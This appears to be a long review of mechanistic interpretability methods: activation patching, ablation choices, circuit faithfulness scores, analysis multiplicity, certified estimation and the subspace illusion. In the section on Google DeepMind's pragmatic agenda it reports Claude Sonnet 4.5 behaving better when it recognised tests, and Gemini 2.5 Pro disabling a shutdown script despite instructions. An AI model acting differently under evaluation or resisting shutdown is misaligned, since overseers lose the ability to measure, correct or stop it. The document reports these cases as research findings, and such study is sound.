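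Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to activation patching, which supplies evidence on the intervention rung. A researcher who shows that patching a set of components changes the output, and then calls the set "the mechanism", implies that those components were necessary for the behaviour and that no others could have produced it. Joshi and colleagues classify the necessity claim as counterfactual, because it concerns what would have happened on a particular input without the components. They recommend patching in both directions as a practical step towards testing it.

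Joshi and colleagues also say that counterfactual claims about a model remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too strong for individual components, because a researcher can find out what the model would have done with one head changed by rerunning the same prompt with that change and any random choices held fixed. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to test. To find out whether the model would have complied if it had not recognised a request as harmful, a researcher needs a change to the activations that removes this recognition and nothing else. Joshi and colleagues list the question of when patching gives the counterfactual answer as an open problem.

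In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence behind them. Roughly half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. Many patching studies, for example, used terms such as "encodes" or "the circuit". The annotators assigned common verbs to rungs of the ladder, so the result depends on how they understood those verbs. An author who writes that a layer "encodes" refusal may mean only that a probe can decode it. Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the field's immature terminology and do not conclude that the findings are unreliable.

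People who hold this view recommend collecting further evidence. If adding a certain vector to the activations makes a model refuse more often, the vector can be used to control refusal. To support the claim that the model also has an internal variable for refusal, a researcher could test whether the vector works on other kinds of prompt, whether it leaves unrelated behaviour alone, and whether it combines with other interventions as a proposed algorithm predicts. How much the researcher has to identify depends on the task. Finding the subspace that holds a group of related concepts may be enough for steering, but editing a single piece of knowledge requires separating it from related knowledge.

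### Explanations as fitted surrogate models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested a great many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared significant by chance. The paper warns of similar false findings about neural networks, and proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a surrogate model, a simpler model fitted to answer questions about the network. Three choices define the task:

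- **A query distribution, μ:** which questions the explanation should answer, and how much weight each one gets.
- **A class of candidates, E:** what form the explanation may take, such as subgraphs or linear probes.
- **An error measure, D:** how to score the difference between the explanation's answer and the network's.

Let C be the network together with its distribution of inputs, q(C) the true answer to query q, and S_e(q) the answer given by candidate explanation e. The candidate's expected error is:

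L(e) = E_{q∼μ}[D(q(C), S_e(q))]

Suppose a model has a logit difference of 5 on the capital prompt, which falls to 2 when a researcher ablates a certain head. Explanation P predicts 5 in both cases, and explanation Q predicts 4 before the ablation and 2 after it. If the two queries have equal weight and D is the absolute difference, the error is (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5 for P and (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 for Q. If the researcher asks only about the unaltered model, the error is 0 for P and 1 for Q, so P has the lower error.

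Several measures from earlier sections fit this scheme. For circuit faithfulness, the candidates are subgraphs and the query is what the model outputs when everything outside the subgraph is ablated. For interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the queries are equally likely interchange interventions, and the error is 0 if the network and algorithm agree and 1 otherwise. IIA is then 1 − L(e), so an IIA of 93% means an expected error of 0.07.

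Writing the task this way distinguishes two problems that a single score may not reveal. If even the best candidate has a large error, the researcher has considered the wrong kind of explanation. If several incompatible candidates tie for the smallest error, the task does not identify a single explanation, and the researcher should report all of them. More precise measurements would not break an exact tie, but different queries might.

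People want explanations for different purposes, so the paper does not prescribe a correct set of queries. But once someone has fixed the three choices, which candidate fits best is a matter of fact. The framework cannot prevent researchers from choosing queries that favour an explanation they already like, but it requires them to disclose the choice. It is meant for testing claims and exempts exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses.

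### Randomised networks as a comparison

The same paper proposes a check against the simplest kind of false finding. Researchers apply their method to the trained network and to copies of it with random weights, which contain none of the computation that training produced. If B is the number of random copies and k is the number whose explanations score at least as well as the original's, the p-value is:

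p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 random copies matches the trained network, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Even 20 copies can give a p-value below 0.05, so the test need not take much compute.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three such tests, all on probes. One is the sentiment test described earlier. In another, probes predicted parts of speech, and only BERT's middle layers differed significantly from their random counterparts. The third measured how well probes could predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model, on their names. Here the researchers kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, and randomised everything after them.

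The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clear towards the end. Most of the geographical information was therefore already in the embeddings, although the trained layers added some. Comparing the trained layers with random guessing would have made all of this information appear to come from the layers.

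The right comparison depends on the claim. Randomising the whole network tests whether training matters at all, keeping the embeddings tests what the later layers contribute, and randomising one block tests whether a finding depends on that block. The paper describes passing such a test as a low bar. A low p-value suggests that training produced something relevant, but two incompatible explanations could both pass. The three experiments also don't show how often patching studies would fail, since probing involves no intervention.

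### Judging explanations by their use

Neel Nanda, who popularised attribution patching, leads a team at Google DeepMind that has largely given up the search for complete explanations. In September 2025, the interviewer Robert Wiblin reported that Nanda considered the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". The team described its alternative that December in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. According to a summary by Google DeepMind, the team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own. Most existing techniques also worked poorly on the behaviours that now matter most, in which large models act in complex environments and reason at length.

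The team starts from a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, then chooses a proxy task, which is a measurable problem on current models that tracks progress towards that goal. Its leading example is an audit of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests had dropped to 0%, largely because it had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted from the model's activations a vector associated with awareness of being evaluated, the rate rose to about 8%. They did this without identifying the circuit or algorithm the model uses to recognise a test.

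The example also shows why causal assumptions still matter to a pragmatist. In a footnote, the team acknowledges that the vector might contain concepts related to misalignment, so subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. They doubt that this happened, but call it an important possibility to check. The 8% is evidence of how the model would behave outside a test only if the subtraction did not cause the behaviour.

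The team's experience with sparse autoencoders led it to rely on proxy tasks. Its members spent much of 2024 measuring how accurately the autoencoders' features reconstructed the original activations and how few features this took. The scores improved, but it was unclear what they meant for anyone using the features. The team learned more by testing a prediction that probes built on a few features would hold up better on new kinds of data, and the prediction turned out to be mostly false. The team reduced its work on autoencoders, though they were still useful for discovering unexpected things, such as a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model.

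The statement also recommends trying simple methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. Changing the prompt was a causal test, and the researchers did not need to examine the model's activations to run it.

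The team concedes that it is giving up on complete reverse-engineering "in a strictly technical sense", but it does not ask others to stop. It counts successfully predicting the effect of an intervention as a proxy task, so a project can still aim at understanding. Later that month, the team released Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), tools for studying the internals of language models. The pragmatists therefore disagree with the earlier accounts mostly about how complete an explanation needs to be.

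One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, and that requiring a use in advance discourages important discoveries. The team replied that this might be true and that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but that too many persist too long with unproductive ideas. The forum post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) raises a different worry. Methods that study a network's internals have to compete with methods that don't and that need fewer resources, so the work that continues may be whatever does best in that comparison, whether or not it produces understanding.

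Joshi and colleagues also object that success on a proxy task supports a conclusion about other situations only if it rules out internal explanations that predict the same success on the proxy but failure elsewhere. A pragmatist therefore needs some of the evidence about causes that pragmatism was supposed to make unnecessary. The objection seems right wherever the proxy differs from the real goal, as it must for a team preparing for future models. It is weaker when researchers can test a method directly on the task they care about.

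### The argument from complexity

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) are more pessimistic in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that large networks, like weather systems and brains, have a very large number of parts that interact through many weak connections. Meteorologists and most psychologists study higher-level patterns rather than following molecules or adding up the contributions of neurons, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should do the same.

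Their main argument is about compression. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind might take less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If such a short text captured what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. A summary has to omit something, and it will tend to omit unusual cases that follow no simple rule, which are often the cases in which a system is dangerous.

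This argument is strong against a short explanation of an entire model, but weaker against a short explanation of a single behaviour. A model needs most of its size for a huge range of facts and skills, so a short account of how it continues a repeated sequence would not imply that the whole model could be explained briefly. But the point about exceptions applies even to small behaviours. Under causal scrubbing, the simplest hypothesis about induction heads did poorly until the researchers added routes and a special case.

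Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record, and describe its returns as "roughly nonexistent". Some of their examples, such as saliency maps, are not interventions on a network's components, so the failure of those methods is little evidence about patching or causal abstraction. The pragmatists at Google DeepMind assess much the same history more favourably, describing real but partial progress, with some useful applications to safety.

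As an alternative, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. Researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a property such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. They have used this method to make models more honest and harder to attack. But it still works by changing activations, so anyone who claims to have found the model's representation of honesty faces the same questions as someone with a steering vector for refusal.

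### The case that networks contain explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) reply most directly to this pessimism in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They hold that a trained network contains implicit explanations of its own behaviour, which researchers can extract. Their argument starts from regularities in the world. For example, a pendulum's position over time could fill a long table, but an equation and a starting position are enough to reproduce it. Training data inherits such regularities, and a network can do well on new inputs only to the extent that it has captured them. An explanation can therefore be right or wrong about the network's internal structure.

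An explanation of a model can be faithful in two senses. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's own, layer by layer. For example, different algorithms for the hierarchical equality task can all be behaviourally faithful to a network without matching its intermediate steps. The circuit faithfulness score measures only behavioural faithfulness, while interchange interventions are an attempt to test explanatory faithfulness.

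Ayonrinde and Jaburi nevertheless agree with the pragmatists that the best explanation depends on which concepts people already have and what they want to do. A rough account may be enough for someone who wants to steer a model, but guaranteeing its safety requires a precise one. They also limit their claims to the network itself. A product built from several models, search tools and repeated sampling may behave in ways that no explanation of a single network would predict.

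The argument from regularity shows at most that a network has structure, which people may not be able to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a compressed file contains the same information as the original but is no easier to understand. A network might likewise rely on what they call alien concepts, which matter to its behaviour but that no explanation could make comprehensible to humans. It might also have memorised some answers, or use a collection of faulty rules of thumb.

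To get from structure to understanding, Ayonrinde and Jaburi formulate a Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The weak form holds that people, given good explanations and enough time, can understand most of the important behaviour of systems like these, and the strong form holds that they can understand all of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument for either form, and say that convincing evidence against the weak one should lead researchers to reconsider their work. Hendrycks and Hiscott reject this optimism, but they too describe it as an assumption that there are processes humans can grasp.

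*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds a condition for realists, who believe that a network implements one particular algorithm. They can claim to have found that algorithm only if the evidence rules out the alternatives, however comprehensible the algorithm is.

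## Does the answer depend on how components are removed and scored?

All the tests described so far depend on choices a researcher makes before intervening. For example, a researcher testing whether a circuit reproduces a behaviour when everything outside it is ablated has to decide what will replace the ablated activations and how to score the result. Reasonable choices can give the same circuit a score above 100% or below 0%. Researchers disagree about whether such differences are measurement problems or correct answers to different questions.

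### What each replacement value deletes

Suppose that one component writes two numbers to the residual stream. The first is 1 if the next word should be a city and 0 if not. The second is 1 for France, −1 for Germany and 0 if the prompt mentions no country. The activation is then (1, 1) on "The capital of France is" and (1, −1) on "The capital of Germany is". A researcher whose prompts are split evenly between the two countries could ablate the component on the France prompt in several ways:

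| Replacement | New activation | What the component now conveys |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | No city is due and there is no country |
| Mean over the prompts | (1, 0) | A city is due |
| Value from a random prompt in the set | (1, 1) or (1, −1) | A city is due, and the other prompt's country |
| Value from the corrupted prompt | (1, −1) | A city is due, and the country is Germany |

Zero ablation deletes both pieces of information. It isn't neutral, because in this example setting the first number to 0 means that no city is due. The other replacements delete only what varies across the prompts. A city is due in every prompt, so they leave the first number at 1.

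Now suppose the researcher doubles the set by adding arithmetic prompts, on which the activation is (0, 0). The mean becomes (0.5, 0), so mean ablation also weakens the signal that a city is due. The network hasn't changed, but the researcher is now testing a broader task. The choice of prompts therefore helps to define the behaviour that a circuit has to explain.

With Gaussian noise, researchers usually add random numbers to the embeddings of certain words, such as the name of a landmark, and let the damage spread through the network. How much information survives depends on the amount of noise. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) varied the amount from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small and found that the circuits changed with it. The overlap between circuits was most erratic at a noise level of about 0.2.

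*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows that the right answer can depend on the replacement value even when researchers know exactly how a network works. One example is a small transformer, built with the Tracr compiler, that reports what proportion of the tokens so far are the letter x. One edge carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing the edge's activation with one from another input changes nothing, so the edge seems unnecessary, but replacing it with zero destroys the position information, so the edge seems essential.

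Conmy and colleagues tested three discovery methods on this transformer. The methods used resampled values, but the answer key listed the edges needed under zero ablation, so the methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used an answer key based on resampling and adapted two of the methods to work on edges, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

### Optimal ablation

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways an ablation can harm a model's performance, deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information the model needs. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which may make the model treat the prompt as a different one or put the model into a state that no training input produced. Replacing (1, 1) with (1, −1) in the example does both, because it deletes France and inserts Germany.

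Li and Janson want to measure deletion alone. They replace the component's activation with whichever constant does the least harm:

a* = argminₐ E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

Here M(X) is the model's ordinary output on prompt X, M(X, a) is its output with the component set to a, and L measures the difference between the two outputs. They find a* by gradient descent, starting from the mean activation. Because a* is the same for every prompt, it cannot carry information about any particular prompt.

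No replacement chosen without regard to the prompt can do less harm on average than the best constant. If the replacement is random, its average harm is an average over the constants it might take, so it cannot be lower than the harm from the best one. Li and Janson therefore attribute any additional harm from zero, mean or resample ablation to spoofing. The argument does not cover replacements taken from a corrupted prompt, because that prompt shares most of its words with the original and the replacement may still carry useful information about it.

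On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation of the median component did 11.1% as much harm as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Most of these components' apparent importance under the standard methods was therefore due to spoofing. The choice of method also affects which components look important. The ranking from optimal ablation had a rank correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from corrupted prompts, compared with about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling and 0.59 for zero ablation.

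The ablation method also made a large difference for circuits. Among circuits with 1,000 edges, the best one under optimal ablation had 32% less error than the best under corrupted prompts, 62% less than under mean ablation and 88% less than under resampling. Li and Janson conclude that small circuits explain more of the behaviour than earlier tests suggested.

They acknowledge an objection to that conclusion, which is that a constant chosen to help the rest of the network perform well may switch on a route the model doesn't normally use. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because a model would waste capacity by keeping many unused routes. But GPT-2 has backup heads that take over when researchers ablate the name movers, so the risk exists even in their main example.

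A later comparison by Mueller and colleagues shows how hard it is to test ablation methods neutrally. They used a simplified form of optimal ablation with edge attribution patching. On the indirect object task in GPT-2, the resulting circuits had a circuit-model distance of 0.30, about the same as with mean ablation and far worse than the 0.03 with corrupted inputs. But their benchmark also uses corrupted inputs for ablation when scoring circuits, which, they note, favours circuits found the same way. On the transformer with a planted circuit, where the answer key does not depend on the ablation used for scoring, optimal ablation did slightly better than corrupted inputs, at 0.77 to 0.73.

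### Rescoring the indirect object circuit

The replacement value is only one of six choices that Miller and colleagues identified in tests of circuits:

- **Granularity:** whether the smallest parts are, for example, whole heads or single neurons.
- **Component type:** whether to ablate nodes, edges or complete paths from input to output.
- **Replacement value:** zero, noise, a mean or a value from another input.
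- **Token positions:** whether to ablate everywhere or only at certain positions.
- **Direction:** whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one.
- **Set:** whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

One paper compared seven influential studies and found that no two had made all the same choices about how to remove and score components. It then changed these choices one at a time for the indirect object circuit. The circuit's original score of 87% came from replacing nodes with means at specified positions.

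Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. With mean values and specified positions, the median was well over 100%. This is awkward for the published circuit because the edge test best matches the hypothesis of Wang and colleagues, who described the circuit as connections between heads at particular positions. Replacing means with resampled values lowered the scores, though the drop was statistically clear only for nodes (p = 0.00001). Ablating at every position lowered the scores further. Some combinations of choices gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit rated the wrong name as more likely than the correct one.

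The score also depended on the size of the averaging set. Wang and colleagues had computed their means from about seven prompts per sentence template, and the score rose steadily as Miller and colleagues enlarged the set.

A circuit's score also depends on how the results are averaged. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.05, or 98%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. Wang and colleagues used the first calculation, and the second gave substantially higher scores for their circuit.

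The circuit's scores also varied widely between prompts, so an average of 87% does not mean that the circuit recovers about 87% on a typical prompt. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit did consistently better when the repeated name came first in the sentence.

A similar problem arises when researchers find a circuit as a set of edges but keep additional edges when they test it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares two ways of scoring circuits that copy a token from earlier in a sequence. Edge-level scoring keeps only the chosen edges, while source-level scoring keeps every outgoing edge from any component with at least one chosen edge. In this comparison, source-level scoring could raise a circuit's accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. A high score may therefore depend on connections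 that the researchers left out of their explanation.

### Mahale's 15,840 analyses

Miller and colleagues tested a few published circuits. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked how much the conclusion would change if different analysts searched for the circuit themselves. The motive was legal, since the European Union's AI Act requires companies to document the general logic of high-risk systems, and a circuit would be poor documentation if a second competent analyst would have reported something incompatible.

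Mahale again used GPT-2 small and the indirect object task, and combined the options for seven choices in every possible way: the discovery objective, the ablation, the type of corrupted prompt, the evaluation metric, the threshold for accepting a circuit, the prompt format and the random seed, which determined the sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the plan in advance. One of the seven discovery objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840 complete sets of choices, called specifications.

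A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about where most of it lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is (sparse, moderate or distributed). In 8,279 cases, no circuit met the threshold, so only 7,561 specifications produced a statement. If N is the number of statements and n_c is the number of specifications that gave statement c, the probability that two specifications disagree is:

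F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

The result was 73.2%, and the highest possible value with the nine statements that occurred is about 89%. The most common statement, from 41.1% of specifications, was that the behaviour depends on a distributed circuit in early layers. The next, from 28.5%, was that it depends on a sparse circuit in late layers. Mahale had set three standards for acceptable documentation, and even the most lenient required at least 80% of specifications to agree.

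The circuits themselves shared few edges. For the median pair, 4% of the edges in either circuit were in both, which is still many times the roughly 0.3% expected for two random circuits of 200 edges.

However, much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. About a third of the circuits had 10 edges and over a quarter had 10,000. Even if a 10,000-edge circuit contained all of a 10-edge one, the two would share only 0.1% of their edges, and such pairs make up about 18% of the total. All the circuits with 10,000 edges led to the same statement, and the counts imply that it was the one about early layers. The difference between the two leading statements may therefore partly reflect circuit size, and the large and small circuits could be compatible. If the few strongest connections are in late layers and thousands of weaker ones are in early layers, an analyst's answer will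 depend on how many connections the threshold includes.

Mahale therefore repeated the comparison with various choices held fixed:

| Pairs compared | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| All specifications | 73.2% |
| Same discovery objective | 70.2% |
| Same ablation | 70.1% |
| Same evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| All specifications, layers only | 57.3% |
| Same circuit size | 27.5% |
| Same circuit size, layers only | 27.1% |
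| Random circuits of the same size | 42.3% |
| Random circuits of the same size, layers only | 38.2% |

"Layers only" means that the statement omits circuit size. The metric influenced the statements more than any other choice, but most pairs of analysts would still disagree if they used the same metric. Comparing circuits of equal size and ignoring size in the statement reduced disagreement to 27.1%, still above the 20% limit that Mahale had set in advance. The 27.1% figure is a better estimate than 73.2% of how often analysts would disagree about where the mechanism is.

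The comparison with random circuits also depends on size. Averaged over pairs of equal size, discovered circuits were more consistent than random ones, so they evidently contain some information about the model. When Mahale pooled all sizes, random circuits disagreed 67.7% of the time, less often than discovered ones. But random circuits with 1,000 or more edges touch every component in the model, so they all lead to the same statement.

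One objection is that circuits with different edges may carry out the same computation, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports for circuits found with common and rare words. To test this, Mahale checked which prompts each circuit got right. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa was 0.015, meaning that nearly all of this agreement was what chance would produce given how often each circuit was right.

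This shows that the circuits in Mahale's collection were not interchangeable, but many of them were also inaccurate. The smallest were right on only about 51% of prompts, whereas the circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* kept most of the model's accuracy. Mahale's largest circuits were right about 95% of the time, but kappa was also below 0.05 for them. Two such circuits could work in much the same way and still have a kappa near zero if their few errors fell on different prompts.

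Another limitation is that the threshold excluded specifications unevenly. It removed 78% of those that used sufficiency (how well a circuit works alone) but only 0.3% of those that used comprehensiveness (the damage from removing the circuit). Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the statements, twice its planned share, and sufficiency for only 12%. The result therefore provides relatively little evidence about circuits that researchers would accept because they reproduce the behaviour.

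Mahale acknowledges that the study covers only one model and one task. Mahale had registered a replication on Pythia-160M but had not yet run it. The software also lacked optimal ablation, so Mahale argues that the measured disagreement is a lower bound for the full range of defensible methods. However, adding a method could also reduce the disagreement if its results matched the most common statement.

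### Variation between prompts

Analysts who use the same method can still find different circuits, because they estimate each edge's importance from a sample of prompts. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of edges in GPT-2 small on individual prompts and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. Edge attribution patching, which approximates these effects using gradients, added noise, and the standard deviation of its estimates often exceeded their mean.

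An average can still be reliable despite this variation. If an edge has a mean effect of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error over 100 independent prompts is only 0.05. But a discovery method also has to decide which edges to keep, and small errors in these averages can move edges with similar scores across the cutoff.

Méloux and colleagues created 100 new datasets for each task by sampling the original prompts with replacement, and searched for a circuit using each dataset. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap between circuits was 0.561, where 1 means identical. It was 0.790 when they generated new prompts and 0.799 when they paraphrased existing ones. Surprisingly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than generating new ones did, so 0.561 may overstate how much results would differ between researchers with separate datasets.

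Changing the settings of the method had larger effects. Méloux and colleagues compared seven variants of edge attribution patching on the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. One variant's circuit for the indirect object task had an overlap of only 0.071 with the most typical circuit, and another's for the Greater-Than task had an overlap of 0.086. However, the indirect object circuits had only 3 to 12 edges, and their answers differed from the model's on at least 69% of prompts, so their disagreement is weak evidence against accurate circuits. The low overlap on the Greater-Than task is more troubling, because that circuit's answers differed from the model's on only 20% of prompts.

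Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. This test treats all edges as equally important, so a circuit might fail it because minor edges change, even if the main ones stay the same.

### Are these different questions?

Some researchers reply that much of this disagreement is legitimate. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines the task. A researcher who wants the indirect object circuit to include whatever makes the model expect a name should use zero ablation. Someone who wants to know how the model chooses between two names, given that it will output one, should replace activations with their means over prompts that all call for a name. Mueller and colleagues similarly hold that the corrupted input and the metric define the task.

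This explains the Tracr result well, where two ablations gave different circuits and both were correct. It also covers the choice between circuits that promote the right answer and circuits that match the model, including its mistakes. But two ablations of the same component are not always equally good ways to measure the same thing. Li and Janson point out that if a researcher wants to know how much the model depends on a head's information, a replacement that passes misleading information to later layers overstates that dependence.

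Other differences come from estimation error rather than from asking different questions. Adding prompts of the same kind to an averaging set should only make the estimated mean more precise, so the steady rise in the indirect object circuit's score as prompts are added suggests that the original set was too small. Edge attribution patching and its variants approximate the same kind of causal effect, so when they select different edges for the same prompts and ablation, at least one selection is wrong.

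Mahale's results do not show how much disagreement falls into each category. Fixing the ablation reduced disagreement by only three percentage points, but other choices, including the metric and the corrupted prompts, still varied. A more direct test would fix every choice that defines the question and vary only the sample of prompts and the method of approximation. Any remaining disagreement would weaken the evidence for a circuit.

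### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity, requires researchers to state the question before they estimate the answer. They have to declare a distribution of inputs, D, a distribution of interventions, Π, and a score, Y, between 0 and 1. The quantity of interest is the average score over both distributions:

θ = E[Y(X, I)], where X ∼ D and I ∼ Π

The choice of interventions, Π, can change the result. Asiaee trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then made a simpler version that kept the 256 most variable of the 512 neurons in one layer. Asiaee then replaced some neurons' activations in both versions with values from another image and checked whether the two versions still gave the same answer. They agreed 99.0% of the time when each neuron had a 10% chance of replacement, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%.

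Asiaee's method then computes a confidence interval for θ at every step, with at least a 95% chance that all of the intervals contain the true value. The researcher can therefore check the results as often as they like. An ordinary 95% interval assumes that the researcher chose the number of trials in advance, so someone who keeps checking and stops when the result looks good will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

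Researchers can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. If such interventions make up 10% of Π but half of the trials, each of those trials gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the weighted average still estimates the original θ. Researchers who search through many circuits and report the best one need to make a further correction.

The guarantee can require few trials. One version of the intervals, which narrows quickly when scores vary little, needed 64 trials to establish that the simplified digit network agreed with the original at least 90% of the time under mild replacement. A more conservative version needed 1,141. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, 102 trials were enough to establish that restoring a set of 13 heads recovered at least 90% of the clean score on average.

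The guarantee covers sampling error for the declared inputs, interventions and score, but does not extend to other kinds of prompt or other replacement values. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several intervention distributions, but researchers still have to justify the distributions they choose. Asiaee also distinguishes estimating an effect from identifying a mechanism, and claims to have solved only the estimation problem. In the GPT-2 experiment, three heads recovered an estimated 96.4% of the clean score, compared with 97.2% for all 13. Either set could be certified at 90%, although each would lead to a different account of which heads matter.

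## Do interventions show the model's normal computation?

Even an exact estimate of an intervention's effect doesn't show how the intervention produced it. A patch may create an off-distribution activation, which the network would not produce on ordinary inputs, and the network may then reach the expected answer by a route it never uses on ordinary prompts. Lin and Liu listed the absence of such routes as one of the assumptions behind patching studies. Other researchers have tried to find out how often that assumption fails.

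### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how the assumption can fail when researchers patch a direction within a component rather than the whole component. For example, a component's activation might have two coordinates. The first is 1 on prompts about France and −1 on prompts about Germany, but later parts of the network don't use it. They do use the second coordinate, which would push them towards "Paris" if it were 1 but is 0 on every ordinary prompt. The model gets the country from another component.

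The activation is therefore a = (1, 0) on the France prompt and b = (−1, 0) on the Germany prompt. A researcher patches from France into Germany along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2:

patched = b + ((a − b) · v) v = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second coordinate is now 1, so the model moves towards "Paris". Patching either coordinate alone has no effect, and neither does patching the whole component, which gives (1, 0). The diagonal appears to carry the country only because it combines a direction that differs between the prompts with one that can influence the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction causally disconnected and the second dormant.

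MLP layers can contain many such combinations. In GPT-2 small, each layer has 3,072 neurons, and a matrix converts their activations into the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations therefore have no effect on later computation.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the indirect object task. The S-inhibition heads send the name movers information about whether the repeated name came first or second. To find a direction carrying this information, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions by gradient descent. They searched an MLP layer that sits between the two groups of heads and that Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, and then the residual stream just after it. They scored each patch by how much it reduced the logit difference, so at 100% the model prefers neither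 name. They also counted how often the patch flipped the model's answer.

| What the researchers patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without the part the name movers' queries ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
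| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect when the part that no later computation uses was removed, and patching the whole layer made the model slightly more confident in the right answer. The residual stream direction passed both checks. The researchers tested on new names and sentence templates, so the MLP result was not simply overfitting. They even found an MLP direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, which suggests that the effect did not depend on anything the layer had learned.

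They found the same pattern for facts in GPT2-XL, a larger version of the model. Patching a single learned direction in an MLP layer could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction, and patching the whole layer did almost nothing. They also showed that such patches are closely related to a popular method of editing facts, which slightly changes one layer's weights. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the layer stored the fact. This may explain why other researchers could edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

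Makelov and colleagues expect the illusion in any MLP layer that lies between a component that writes a feature to the residual stream and one that reads it. They argue that the layer's neurons will vary with the feature, because their input comes from the stream, and that some combination of these neurons will be able to write the feature back. However, they demonstrated the illusion in only two tasks.

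They also consider another interpretation, in which the MLP layer really contains two directions that carry the feature but cancel out (in the two-dimensional example, (1, 1) and (1, −1)). They find this less plausible because it would require almost exact cancellation, and because the same argument would apply to every MLP layer along the route.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They agree that directions like these will be common, but see them as part of how networks distribute information. On ordinary inputs, activations vary both in directions that affect the output of later weights and in directions that don't. A direction that faithfully represents a feature can therefore have a disconnected part, and if removing that part weakens the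 direction's effect, that would not show that the direction is spurious.

They illustrate this with a toy network from the original paper, which has three hidden neurons, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, so it copies its input. The obvious explanation is that h₃ carries the input to the output. If the input is 1, patching h₃ from a run with input 5 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along the diagonal of h₁ and h₂ instead gives (3, 2, 1) and also an output of 5.

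Wu and colleagues then apply the test for illusions to h₃. Removing the part of its direction that is orthogonal to the output weights leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector raises the output only from 1 to 1.8. So the one direction that everybody considers genuine seems to fail the test.

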